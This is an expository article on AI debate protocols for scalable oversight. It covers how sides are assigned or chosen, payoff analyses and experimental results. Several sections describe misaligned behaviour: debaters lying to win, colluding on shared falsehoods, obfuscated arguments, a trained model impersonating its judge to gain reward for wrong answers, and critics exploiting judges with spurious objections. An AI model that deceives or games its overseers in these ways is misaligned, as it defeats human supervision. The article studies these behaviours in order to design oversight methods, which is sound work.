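# Choosing, conceding and refusing sides in AI debate protocols

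## How an AI debate works and where a side gets decided

AI debate is a proposed method for training an AI model on questions whose answers its supervisors cannot check for themselves. Two models, the debaters, argue before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. The judge reads the exchange and gives a verdict, which serves as the reward that trains the debaters. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method and let each debater choose its own answer. Most experimenters since then have assigned each debater an answer to defend. Because the assigned answers conflict, at least one debater has to argue for something false, and training would reward it whenever it won.

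### Why anyone would train a model this way

Irving and colleagues begin with how people supervise models on easier tasks. If a person can do a task, they can demonstrate it for the model to imitate. If they can't do it but can recognise success, as with a robot's backflip, they can score the model's attempts. Supervision becomes difficult when a person can't tell a good answer from a bad one, even with an explanation, because the flaw is too subtle. A second model could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be flawed, and the first model could point that out in turn. If the two models keep responding to each other this way, the exchange becomes a debate.

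The hope is that judging the exchange takes less skill than answering the question. A novice at Go cannot tell whether a champion's move is good, but if two strong programs play on from that move to the end of the game, the novice can count the score. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the public announcement of the idea, compares the judge to a jury that hears opposing expert witnesses. The approach depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that in a debate, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They add that only experiments can show whether this holds in a particular setting.

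The obvious alternative to debate is to have the judge score one model's answers directly. Both methods use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm makes high-reward outputs more likely. If the judge makes systematic mistakes, the model tends to learn to exploit them, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a single model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. The trained model learned to insert passages that impersonated the judge, and earned high rewards for wrong answers. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the reward.) In a debate, an opponent rewarded for exposing errors should make such tricks less likely to succeed.

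### One debate, from question to reward

Suppose a debate is about how many prime numbers there are below 64, a smaller version of an example from Irving and colleagues. The judge can add, and can test whether one number is prime, but does not have time to test them all. The first debater, Alice, answers 19. The true count is 18, and the second debater, Bob, disputes her answer.

Alice now has to split the claim into 11 primes from 0 to 31 and 8 from 32 to 63. The judge confirms that 11 and 8 make 19. Since the total is wrong, at least one part must be wrong, and Bob points to the upper half, which actually contains 7 primes. Alice splits that half into 4 primes from 32 to 47 and 4 from 48 to 63, and Bob points to the upper part again. The next three splits narrow the disputed claim to 2 primes from 48 to 55, then 1 from 48 to 51, then 1 from 48 to 49. After the sixth split, Alice has to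 maintain that 49 is prime. The judge works out that 49 is 7 times 7 and gives the verdict to Bob.

If Alice had answered 18 and split it honestly, every part would have been true and Bob could not have pointed to a false one. The method also scales well. Each split halves the range, so a dispute about the first million numbers needs about twenty splits and still only one primality test. Counting primes is an easy case because the judge never errs and a mechanical rule breaks each claim into smaller ones. A dispute about the design of a computer program has neither of these advantages.

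The verdict then becomes a reward, say 1 for Bob and 0 for Alice. It can also be a fraction. Kenton and colleagues (2026) polled their judge model eight times per debate and paid the first debater the share of votes in its favour, *r*, and the second 1 − *r*, so that six votes out of eight gave 0.75 and 0.25. This is a zero-sum payoff, meaning that one debater's gain is exactly the other's loss. (Strictly, these two rewards add up to one. Taking a half from each makes the sum zero and leaves the incentives as they were.)

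Training repeats the game over many questions, usually by self-play, in which a model improves by playing against itself. Kenton and colleagues used one model for both roles, with different prompts, so the opponent grew stronger whenever the model did. The process ideally settles at an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither debater can gain by changing only its own. In the prime-counting game, Alice's equilibrium strategy is to state the true count. Irving and colleagues hope that something similar holds for ordinary questions, so that at every equilibrium both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. But a winning strategy can exist without the learner ever finding it, as Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*.

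Most debate experiments involve no training. For instance, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) prompted existing models to argue and counted the judges' correct verdicts, as a proxy for what debate might do as a training method. Such experiments measure how well a judge does with current debaters, but they give much weaker evidence about what a debater would learn from the rewards.

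### Judge accuracy and answer accuracy

Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the truth. Answer accuracy is the share of questions on which the debater chose a true answer. Either can change without the other changing.

A better critic can raise a judge's accuracy without improving the answers being judged. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. A second model criticises each answer, and the judge accepts or rejects it. At first the judge accepts 60 of the 70 true answers and rejects 10 of the 30 false ones, so 70 of its verdicts are correct. Then the critic improves, and the judge still accepts 60 true answers but now rejects 25 false ones, which raises its accuracy from 70% to 85%.

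Conversely, answer accuracy can rise without any gain in judge accuracy. Suppose the first model learns to answer 85 of 100 questions correctly while the critic learns to pressure the judge, who accepts 60 of the 85 true answers and 5 of the 15 false ones. The judge then reaches 70 correct verdicts, the same as at the start, although answer accuracy has risen by 15 points. The first model still gains by being right, because a true answer wins 71% of the time and a false one 33%. Kenton and colleagues (2026) describe a broadly similar pattern in concurrent training runs by Wells and colleagues, in which the answers improved while the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections.

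Lechner and colleagues formally distinguish a debater's mistakes from its losses. In round $t$ the first debater proposes an answer $\hat{y}_t$, the judge returns a verdict $\tilde{y}_t$ on which answer is correct, and the truth is $y_t$. The debater's mistakes are the rounds where $\hat{y}_t \neq y_t$, and its losses are the rounds where $\tilde{y}_t \neq \hat{y}_t$. So answer accuracy compares the answer with the truth, judge accuracy compares the verdict with the truth, and the reward compares the verdict with the answer. The truth affects the reward only through the judge. If the judge's rule is sound and both debaters already know it, perfect play brings both mistakes and losses to zero, so one count can stand in for the other. This is not guaranteed when debaters have to learn the rule from the judge's verdicts.

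A few bad verdicts can cause many mistakes. For any constant *d* above 1, Lechner and colleagues construct problems on which the best deterministic learner makes at most *d* mistakes when the judge is always right, but *k* corrupted verdicts force every learner into a number of mistakes that grows at least in proportion to *d* times *k*. These are worst cases built for a proof, and typical questions may well lead to fewer mistakes. Still, they show that a judge who errs 2% of the time will not always produce a model that errs about 2% of the time.

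Whether answer accuracy or judge accuracy matters more depends on what happens after training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in a blog post, which shares the title *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* with their paper, that at deployment they keep only the first debater's first response and discard the rest of the debate. Answer accuracy is therefore the goal, and judge accuracy matters as a means to it. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate as a training method, also treats the accuracy of the model that proposes answers as the final measure. But a debater that is assigned an answer doesn't choose one, so there is no answer accuracy to measure. Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters on assigned sides for *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), so they report a gain in judge accuracy.

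Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, argue that a judge does more harm in training by accepting a wrong answer (a false endorsement) than by rejecting a right one, because the first error teaches the model that flawed reasoning earns a reward, while the second only withholds one. The difference is probably one of degree, since many training algorithms compare several answers to the same question, and under those, rejecting a right answer also discourages it.

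### Who decides the sides

In a free-choice debate, the form used in the 2018 proposal, both debaters choose their own positions and can agree. In a proposer-critic debate, both models are also free to choose, but only the proposer produces an answer. The critic reads it and says whether it agrees, and why. Elasky and colleagues use this version so that no model has to defend a position it believes is false.

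In an assigned-side debate, the experimenter decides which side each debater argues. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of statements about little-known technologies, one true and one false, and gave each debater one. They also required each debater to keep to a consistent line of reasoning, because they worried that models fine-tuned for truthfulness would otherwise drift towards a shared position and express it in different words.

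Open debate, which Kenton and colleagues introduced in 2024, falls between assignment and free choice. One debater defends the answer it prefers, and the other automatically gets the opposite answer. Like assignment, this guarantees a contested debate, in which the two debaters defend different answers. Under free choice, both debaters may choose the same answer.

Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, where a single model argues for an assigned answer without an opponent. In open consultancy, the model chooses the answer. The choice of baseline affects how good debate looks, because a consultant that has to defend wrong answers half the time makes the judge's task harder for reasons unrelated to the missing opponent.

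A debater can also leave its side by conceding or refusing. Concession means giving up a position after the debate has begun. In the 2018 game, a debater resigns once it sees no way to change the judge's mind. Refusal comes earlier, when the model declines to defend its assigned side at all. Both can happen with current models, whose developers train them to be honest. Kenton and colleagues (2024) warn that this training may hamper a model that has to argue dishonestly.

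| Option | Who decides | May the two agree? | Must anyone defend what it believes false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned-side debate | The experimenter | No | Yes, if both debaters believe the same answer |
| Open debate | One debater; the other gets the opposite side | No | The opponent must, if it shares the first debater's belief |
| Free-choice debate | Each debater for itself | Yes | No |
| Proposer-critic debate | The proposer picks the answer; the critic picks whether to agree | Yes | No, unless only disagreement pays |
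| Concession | A debater, midway | Yes, from then on | Not after conceding |
| Refusal | A debater, before the first argument | The planned contest does not take place | Not the model that refuses |

The "unless" in the proposer-critic row matters because a reward can fix a side that the instructions leave open. In one version of their 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but gave it a reward of 1 − *r*, which was highest when the judge rejected the solution. By late in training the critic routinely attacked, which turned the proposer-critic debate into an open debate in practice. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this as part of the design. They liken the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, who makes the strongest available case whatever the facts, and they care only about the honesty of the first answer.

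### False and believed false

The last column of the table concerns the debater's belief, which can differ from the truth. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, observe that most debate experiments treat the debater with the wrong answer as the liar. Lying, though, requires the speaker to believe that the claim is false. A debater with the wrong answer may sincerely believe it, and might then argue as well as its opponent. The opponent may then be defending the correct answer against its own belief.

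This is not a rare corner case. In the 2024 experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the debater model's own preferred answer was correct on 88% of questions about a text that the judge could not see, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of questions involving images. On the remaining 12%, 16% and 29%, it preferred the wrong answer. Put two copies of that model into an assigned-side debate on one of those questions, and the copy defending the truth is the insincere one. (Some of these preferences were surely guesses, which would make "belief" too strong a word.)

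Measuring a model's beliefs takes care for the same reason. Carro and colleagues (2025) put 300 moral dilemmas and contentious questions to four models, five times each, and took each model's most common response as its stance. They then reworded the questions and discarded every question on which any model changed its stance, leaving 145. This measures how stable an answer is across repetition and rewording. Such stability seems a reasonable minimum for calling something a belief, although a habit from training could be just as stable.

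The models were more persuasive when they defended stances they held. Because the questions had no agreed right answers, this is not direct evidence that true positions are easier to defend. If the result carries over to factual questions, a debate will help the judge where the debaters' beliefs are mostly correct, but may mislead the judge where they are not. Letting debaters choose their sides would not remove this problem, because two sincere copies of the 2024 model would probably both have defended the same error on the questions it got wrong.

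## The original proposal, in which debaters pick their own answers

Irving and colleagues set out the game in five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge looks at the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who wins.
5. The payoff is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

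The judge also needs to know what counts as winning, and the suggested instruction is "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." A debater may answer that the question is too hard to settle, but it must defend that answer like any other, because otherwise debaters could claim ignorance on every question.

Irving and colleagues give two reasons for leaving the answers to the debaters. The experimenter doesn't have to work out in advance what fooling a judge would involve, and doesn't explicitly train a model to deceive. (A debater that picks a false answer and wins still collects the reward. It just had the option of telling the truth.)

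After training, the user can stop at step 2. The user could also simulate a thousand debates on the question and see which answer tends to win, a slower alternative that Irving described in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019).

### The holiday debate

The paper's example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. If the judge could reliably rank any two destinations, the debate could end there, and to be safe, Alice would have to open with the best destination in the world, because Bob could beat any other. But this judge prefers Bali for its warmth, having forgotten about needing a passport. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, so the judge now prefers Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the judge goes back to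 preferring Bali.

The judge might have felt sure after any of these statements, so the judge's confidence can't be used to decide when to stop. The debate ends when one debater resigns because they see no reply that would change the judge's mind.

Suppose Alice had said "Wait, no... Hawaii!" instead of mentioning the passport. Hawaii may well be better than both Alaska and Bali, but under the rules Bob should win, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska and Alice has abandoned her answer. Holding debaters to their answers keeps debates short. The judge follows a single line of argument through an enormous tree of possible points and counterpoints, and the opponent would have to start again each time a debater changed answers.

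Commenting on the paper by Irving and colleagues, the writer Wei Dai asked what happens to a debater that honestly changes its mind, perhaps after hearing something it hadn't considered. Under the rule above, it loses. Irving and colleagues concede that this would be unnatural among people, who learn from each other as they talk, but they are interested in the end of training, when both debaters already use the best arguments available. Before that point, a debater that discovers its own mistake has no reason to admit it unless the designer rewards resigning, because resigning otherwise scores the same as losing, while bluffing might still win.

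### When the truth is the better choice

Take a question with one true answer and one tempting false one, and let *q* be the chance that the false answer beats the true one in a debate. If both debaters give the same answer, neither has an advantage, so count that as one half each. A debater's expected reward is then:

| | Opponent gives the true answer | Opponent gives the false answer |
|---|---|---|
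| **True answer** | 1/2 | 1 − *q* |
| **False answer** | *q* | 1/2 |

Suppose the opponent tells the truth with probability *p*. The true answer earns $p/2 + (1-p)(1-q)$ on average and the false answer earns $pq + (1-p)/2$. Subtract the second from the first and *p* cancels, leaving

$$\tfrac{1}{2} - q.$$

So a debater does better by choosing the true answer when *q* is below one half and a false one when *q* is above it, whatever the opponent does.

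In the prime-counting debate, a careful opponent can refute almost any false count, so *q* might be 0.2 if the debaters sometimes make mistakes. Against a truthful opponent, a debater then scores 0.5 by telling the truth and 0.2 by lying. Against a lying opponent, the scores are 0.8 and 0.5, so telling the truth is better by 0.3 in both cases.

Now suppose instead that the judge already believes the wrong answer. Irving and colleagues worry about this case, since people tend to judge an argument by whether they like its conclusion. Let *q* be 0.7. Against a truthful opponent, a debater earns 0.7 by lying and 0.5 by telling the truth. Against a lying opponent, a debater earns 0.5 by lying and 0.3 by telling the truth. Both debaters therefore end up defending the same falsehood, and neither tells the judge about the true answer. Each earns 0.5 on average, the same as two honest debaters would,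 so an experimenter who watched only the average rewards would not notice the problem.

A low average *q* is not enough. If *q* is 0.1 on four questions out of five and 0.8 on the fifth, the average is only 0.24, but a debater that can recognise the fifth kind of question will lie on it every time. Similarly, if a question has nine false answers, the debater needs only one that can win, even if the other eight are hopeless.

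### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

The central claim of Irving and colleagues, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, is a reason to expect a low *q*. But even when the opponent can easily find a refutation, *q* stays high if the refutation does not persuade the judge.

The theoretical support for the proposal comes from an analogy with complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. In the analogy, the judge is a program that runs in polynomial time, which means roughly that its running time stays manageable as questions grow. Such a judge can solve problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to verify, by checking a single model's answer. It can solve problems in PSPACE by judging a debate between two perfect players. PSPACE is believed to be far larger than NP and includes perfect play in any board game of limited length. Irving and colleagues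 say this is only an analogy, because it assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge makes no errors.

Limited debaters run into obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find with a realistic amount of computation. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) explains that a dishonest debater can use such an argument to force a draw in the classic game. In a draw, *q* equals one half, so the rewards favour neither truth nor falsehood.

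Later theorists have tried to make obfuscation a losing strategy, and their protocols no longer let both debaters choose an answer. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), one model answers the question and the other disputes the answer. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) keeps these roles. Alice, who answers, splits her claim into smaller claims, and Bob, who disputes it, either picks one to pursue or shows that her whole case would fail if a few of them were wrong.

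Suppose Alice's claim is true if most published papers support it, and she says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half the papers support it, so she has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, or a quarter of those she lists as supporting. If Bob checks a random paper from her list, he has at least a one-in-four chance of catching her. If she had said that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single error could overturn it, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The protocol therefore lets him win by pointing out how fragile her case is.

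With three levels of splitting like the first, Bob catches a lying Alice in at least one of every 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 runs on average. About 190 runs give him a 95% chance of catching her at least once, whereas checking every branch, with 99 papers at each level, would take almost a million checks. For questions that split into pieces in this robust way, Li and colleagues prove that honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and that no protocol can do substantially better while treating human judgement as a black box. For arguments that depend on every step being right, the central claim is still unproven.

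### Kovařík and Carey's model

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) presents a model for calculating which answers win, instead of assuming a value for *q*. Both debaters know the true state of the world, choose answers simultaneously and then argue in turn. If each can work out how any pair of answers would fare under the best arguments, choosing an answer becomes a game like the one in the table above, with a row and a column for every possible answer. A random speaking order makes the game symmetric, so matching answers are worth the same to both sides. A debate is "truth-promoting" if every equilibrium leads to a true answer.

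They then study a simple version called feature debate. The world is a long list of numbers between 0 and 1, the features, and the question asks for the value of some function of them. In each of *N* rounds, each debater reveals one feature. Revealed features are always genuine, on the reasoning that an opponent would expose a fake. The judge, who knows how likely each possible world is, updates an estimate $\hat{f}$ of the answer after each revelation, but does not allow for the debaters having selected the evidence. If the debaters answered $a_1$ and $a_2$, the first one's payoff is

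$$|\hat{f} - a_2| - |\hat{f} - a_1|,$$

so a debater gains by ending up closer to the judge's estimate than its opponent.

Truth wins whenever the answer depends on no more than *N* features, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. With one more feature, the judge's answer can be completely wrong. Suppose the question is whether four gauges all read exactly 1, when each could have shown anything from 0 to 1, and in fact they all do. An honest debater can reveal all four readings in four rounds. If there are only three rounds, the opponent can spend its turns on irrelevant facts and leave one gauge unrevealed. The judge still considers an exact 1 on that gauge vanishingly unlikely, so the estimate stays at 0 when the correct answer is 1. Debaters who can choose their answers freely will foresee this, and both will answer 0.

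Debate also fails when the question is whether an even or odd number of features equal 1. Every new fact can reverse the answer, and a judge who expects few 1s will swing from one confident belief to its opposite. A dishonest debater can also stall by raising alarming facts that have innocent explanations, each of which takes the honest debater a round to answer.

In the model, debate does better on questions where each fact counts separately for or against. If belief is measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), the weights of these facts add up. Suppose the judge starts undecided, the facts in favour weigh 3, 2, 0.5 and 0.5, and those against weigh 2 and 1. In two rounds each side reveals its two strongest facts, and the judge ends at 5 − 3 = 2, or a probability of 88%. With all the facts the total would be 3, or 95%. The only equilibrium is for both debaters to answer 88%, which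 is seven percentage points too low.

Kovařík and Carey also derive a warning sign that doesn't require knowing the truth. If rerunning the debate with the speaking order reversed changes the rewards a lot, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting.

### When both debaters give the same answer

If honesty is the winning strategy, the debaters will usually agree. Wei Dai asked what such a debate would look like, and Irving replied that the structure of the rest of the game "doesn't matter" once both debaters have given the same true answer. This is right for the user, who already has the answer, but the training algorithm still assigns a reward.

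Suppose Alice and Bob both recommend Alaska. Alice mentions the price of flights, and Bob describes the glaciers at length. Their answers are equally good, but the debate is zero-sum, so the judge has to name a winner. If the judge enjoys the glaciers, Bob gets 1 and Alice gets 0. Across many such debates, the answer "Alaska" earns one half on average, so the rewards neither strengthen nor weaken it, but they do strengthen whatever distinguished Bob. This could be a useful extra detail, which the judge is told to look for, or fluency and confidence.

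The debaters may also agree on something false. By the table above, a debater that switches to the true answer raises its expected reward from one half to 1 − *q*. For a blatant error with *q* at 0.2, that is a gain of 0.3. For a slight error that the judge can barely detect, *q* might be 0.49 and the gain only 0.01, which noise in the verdicts could easily hide. Irving worried that ties might become an attractor, giving debaters an incentive to choose the same answer even when it is slightly wrong.

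Agreement can also raise *q* over time. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, lose the ability to refute lies because they no longer encounter any, and then one starts lying again and wins. For example, *q* in the table might rise from 0.2 to 0.6 while nobody is lying, and lying would then be the better strategy. Training against a pool of earlier versions of the model sometimes prevents such cycles.

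Irving and colleagues reject the obvious fix, rewarding both debaters when both are honest, because the judge cannot independently recognise honesty, so the debaters could collude on a pair of consistent lies. Kovařík and Carey also expect collusion if the payoff is no longer zero-sum, with each debater keeping quiet about the other's faults.

### The MNIST experiment

The 2018 paper contains one machine-learning experiment, on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only a few pixels of each image. Before the debates, Irving and colleagues trained it on randomly chosen non-blank pixels. It recognised 59.4% of digits from six pixels and 48.2% from four. In the debates, two players who could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels. They could choose pixels to mislead the judge but could not fake them.

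The experimenters assigned one player to be honest and always argue for the true digit, and the other to be the liar. Both declared their digits before revealing any pixels, and the judge then picked whichever of the two digits looked more likely. The liar could choose which false digit to argue for. The experimenters modelled this choice by playing a game for each of the nine false digits and giving the liar the win if it won any of these games.

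The honest player won on 88.9% of images with six pixels and 85.2% with four. The judge is right exactly when the honest player wins, so these figures are also the judge's accuracy. Irving and colleagues wrote in the public announcement that an image probably contains more pixels that convincingly support the truth than support a lie.

The jump from 59.4% to 88.9% mixes two tasks, however, because the unaided judge chose among ten digits and the debate judge between two. A second version makes a fairer comparison. There the liar did not have to declare a digit, the judge chose among all ten, and any wrong choice counted as a win for the liar:

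| Pixels shown | Judge on random pixels | Debate, no digit declared in advance | Debate, digits declared in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

On the same ten-way task, debate added 15 points with six pixels and 11.5 with four. Making the liar commit to an answer in advance helps the judge considerably, because the liar can no longer choose an answer to fit the pixels already revealed.

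Irving and colleagues defend the assigned roles on the ground that if the honest player beats every liar, honesty is the optimal strategy and a fully trained debater would adopt it. But it didn't beat every liar. With six pixels and declared digits, the liar won on 9.6% of images even when it moved first, which is the weaker position. On those images, a debater with a free choice and a truthful opponent would do better to lie. The experiment therefore predicts false answers on roughly one image in ten if the debaters choose for themselves and play well. It can't show whether they would learn to do so, because the players used a search algorithm and involved no training. Experiments in which current language models choose their own positions came much later, such as those of Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*

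*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a reworking of the MNIST game, does let both debaters give the same answer. It divides each image into 36 cells, shows the judge four of them, and trains the judge on the debates. The first debater declares a digit, then the second does. When the digits matched, as they often did, the payoff was zero whichever cells the debaters revealed, so neither had any reason to reveal informative ones. In two-turn debates, a judge that saw only the cells was right on 58.4% of images, slightly below the 60.6% accuracy of an ordinary classifier on random cells. Yet the first debater's declared digit was right on 93.8% of images, even though the judge was learning almost nothing from the debate.

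When the judge could also see the declared digits, its accuracy rose to 94.0%, mostly because it learned to believe the first debater. Another remedy was to let the second debater declare its digit only after all the cells were showing. The first debater then had to reveal good evidence in case its opponent chose a rival digit. This raised the accuracy of the judge who saw only cells to 87.8%, although answer accuracy fell to 88.1%. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* still recommends allowing matching answers, because outside a fixed list of digits there is no reliable way to tell whether two answers really differ.

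The reworking also adds a comparison with consultancy. With a frozen judge like the one from 2018, debate at full strength produced more accurate answers than consultancy on all six sets of images, by 4.8 to 22.9 points. But debate was hardly more accurate than averaging the frozen judge's guesses over every possible choice of cells, and it had no meaningful advantage over consultancy once the judge had trained on the protocol. Some of the 2018 gain may therefore have come from the honest player blocking pixel combinations that fooled a judge that hadn't trained on the protocol. Digits are an easy test in this respect, because even random pixels usually point towards the right digit, while few random sentences from a long book would point towards the right answer to a question about its plot.

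## Assigned sides, why experiments use them and what they reward

In 2019, an OpenAI team that included Irving and Christiano ran debates between people, with roles like those of the honest player and the liar in the MNIST game. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* that one debater defended the correct answer and stayed honest throughout, while the other defended a clearly worse answer. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems. One problem is whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

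These roles suited the team's purpose because finding out how a debater could win dishonestly required someone to try. In free-form debates, the dishonest debater dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, or switched between meanings of an ambiguous claim as convenient. The team changed the rules to block each trick and then tried again.

The judge knew that exactly one debater was trying to be helpful and truthful. Barnes and colleagues reasoned that if honesty beats every dishonest strategy under that assumption, the best strategy is honest, and it doesn't matter what the judge does when both debaters lie. They were less sure about training, because a model that starts out fairly dishonest needs a reward for becoming slightly less so, and a judge who only prefers complete honesty to dishonesty may not provide one. A commenter on the post thought the judge might provide that reward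 anyway, since the more blatant of two liars usually gets caught first.

### From people to language models

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) assigned sides at random in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their debaters, mostly students from New York University's debate team, had read a science-fiction story that the judge could not see. Each question came with the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The debaters could reveal short quotations, up to about 1.8% of the story per round, and the judge received a small penalty for each extra round.

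Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. In 46% of the debates the judge got wrong, the debater with the correct answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a better debater might have found. In consultancy, 52% of errors came from consultants hiding the relevant evidence, which a better consultant would presumably do more often. The comparison is a little imperfect because consultancy was added partway through data collection. When GPT-4 argued, debate and consultancy did equally well.

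By late 2023, random assignment had become part of a joint research agenda from Anthropic and New York University. Under this agenda, quoted in Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, two debaters each try to persuade the judge to choose "their assigned answer" to a two-choice question.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) then got a clear positive result with language models as debaters. They used the same kind of story questions and told each debater which answer to defend. The debates ran for three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument, and software marked whether each quotation appeared in the story. For the main results, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade a judge.

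| | Debate | Consultancy | No help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Model judges | 76% | 54% | 48% |

A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed more than half the gap between no help and full access.

Khan and colleagues ran every consultancy twice, once for each answer, so a judge who believed every consultant would score exactly 50%. Julian Michael said in his 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the model judge was far too easy to exploit and believed the consultant about 90% of the time. A judge that accepted 94% of the true cases and 86% of the false ones would score 54% overall, matching the consultancy result. Much of debate's 22-point lead with model judges may therefore come from the judge's credulity, since a judge cannot believe both sides of a debate.

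### The case for assignment

Assigning sides ensures that every debate is contested. Two copies of one model tend to prefer the same answer, so if they could choose sides, many debates would contain no disagreement. Experimenters would learn little from those debates but still have to pay the human judges.

Assigning sides also controls how much the judge can learn just from seeing who defends what. Suppose a model that answers 90% of questions correctly defends its own answer. A judge who always accepts that answer will be right 90% of the time without supervising anything. A judge who starts a debate with no idea which of the two sides is right, and finishes at 84% accuracy, is right less often but has gained 34 points from the arguments. If a coin decides the sides, a judge who simply trusts the consultant will be right 50% of the time, and so will one who simply trusts the first debater.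 Experimenters can then compare consultancy and debate directly, because both judges start from the same 50% baseline.

In his 2024 post *Open consultancy*, Fabien Roger argued that a consultant that chooses its own answer is usually more useful than one that defends a random answer, so researchers should use it as the baseline. A researcher who worked on the consultancy and debate experiments replied, agreeing that nobody should use coin-flip consultancy to answer real questions. The experiments used an even split to measure how much useful information each protocol gives the judge, because a difference is easiest to detect when the judge starts with no such information. Roger accepted this as a "debugging baseline", but said he often read such papers as attempts to work out how to use untrustworthy experts, and that for this purpose debate should have to beat the best alternative.

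Researchers have to take steps to keep the odds even between the two sides. Michael and colleagues used fictional stories, so that judges could almost never guess the answer from what they already knew. Before the arguments began, judges put the chance of either answer between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. The researchers also held back each speech until both debaters had finished, because the dishonest debater often took longer and the judge might have noticed. Khan and colleagues had their model judges read each debate in both orders, because these judges favoured one place in the order over the other.

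Assignment also helps when both debaters believe the same wrong answer. If they chose freely, the judge would never hear the case for the right one. With assigned sides, one of them has to make that case, even without believing it. Barnes and colleagues saw a related benefit. While writing dishonest arguments for their physics problems, they discovered that several questions were underspecified and that a different answer was quite reasonable.

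Assigned-side debate depends on someone supplying two answers, one of them true. In the story experiments, the people who wrote the test questions supplied both. When no person can answer the question, a model has to supply the candidates, and both may be false, in which case the debate still produces a winner and a reward.

The even prior also discards the model's track record, which a real supervisor would want to use. Suppose a model prefers the right answer 88% of the time, and a debate triples the judge's odds on the other answer. A judge who started at 50% now gives the other answer 75%. A judge who knew the model's record started with odds of about 7.3 to 1 for the preferred answer, and after the debate still favours the preferred answer at about 2.4 to 1, or 71%.

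Even so, Roger sees a reason for the judge to ignore the model's record during training. If the judge learns that the model nearly always picks the right side, it may give every argument the highest score, and then the model can't learn anything more from the rewards. He suggests training the judge on arguments for randomly chosen sides and having it score every argument as if its side were random, even when the model chose it.

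### Judges who already have an opinion

In most of the story experiments, the judge had little information before the debate. Carro and colleagues (2026) studied judges who already had a view. Their 100 pairs of statements cover ten scientific and technological developments. In one pair about supersonic aircraft, the true statement is that US policy in the 1970s constrained an existing market, and the false one is that it focused on exploratory research. People who think that supersonic aircraft never existed tend to believe the false one. The researchers recruited 507 people across five experiments. About half of these people began with a mistaken view of the general topic.

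Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The prompt included the rule "You are not allowed to concede or abandon your assigned statement", which was repeated before every turn. The debaters also had to keep to their line of reasoning even where it conflicted with what they knew. A debater that agreed with its opponent was therefore not allowed to tell the judge.

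| Judge | Protocol | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

For people, the gain from debate is statistically significant and the small loss from consultancy is not. This is weaker evidence that debate beats consultancy than it may seem. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, and at those sizes the final gap of nine points is only slightly more than one standard error. The debate group also started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve.

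Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved significantly, while Gemma, a small open model, got significantly worse and ended slightly below chance. The changes for Gemini 3 Flash and for Claude Sonnet 4 in debate could be noise. A judge that is already right 85% of the time has a lot of room to get worse when a stronger model writes 300 words defending the false answer, although GPT-5.2 was in the same position and improved.

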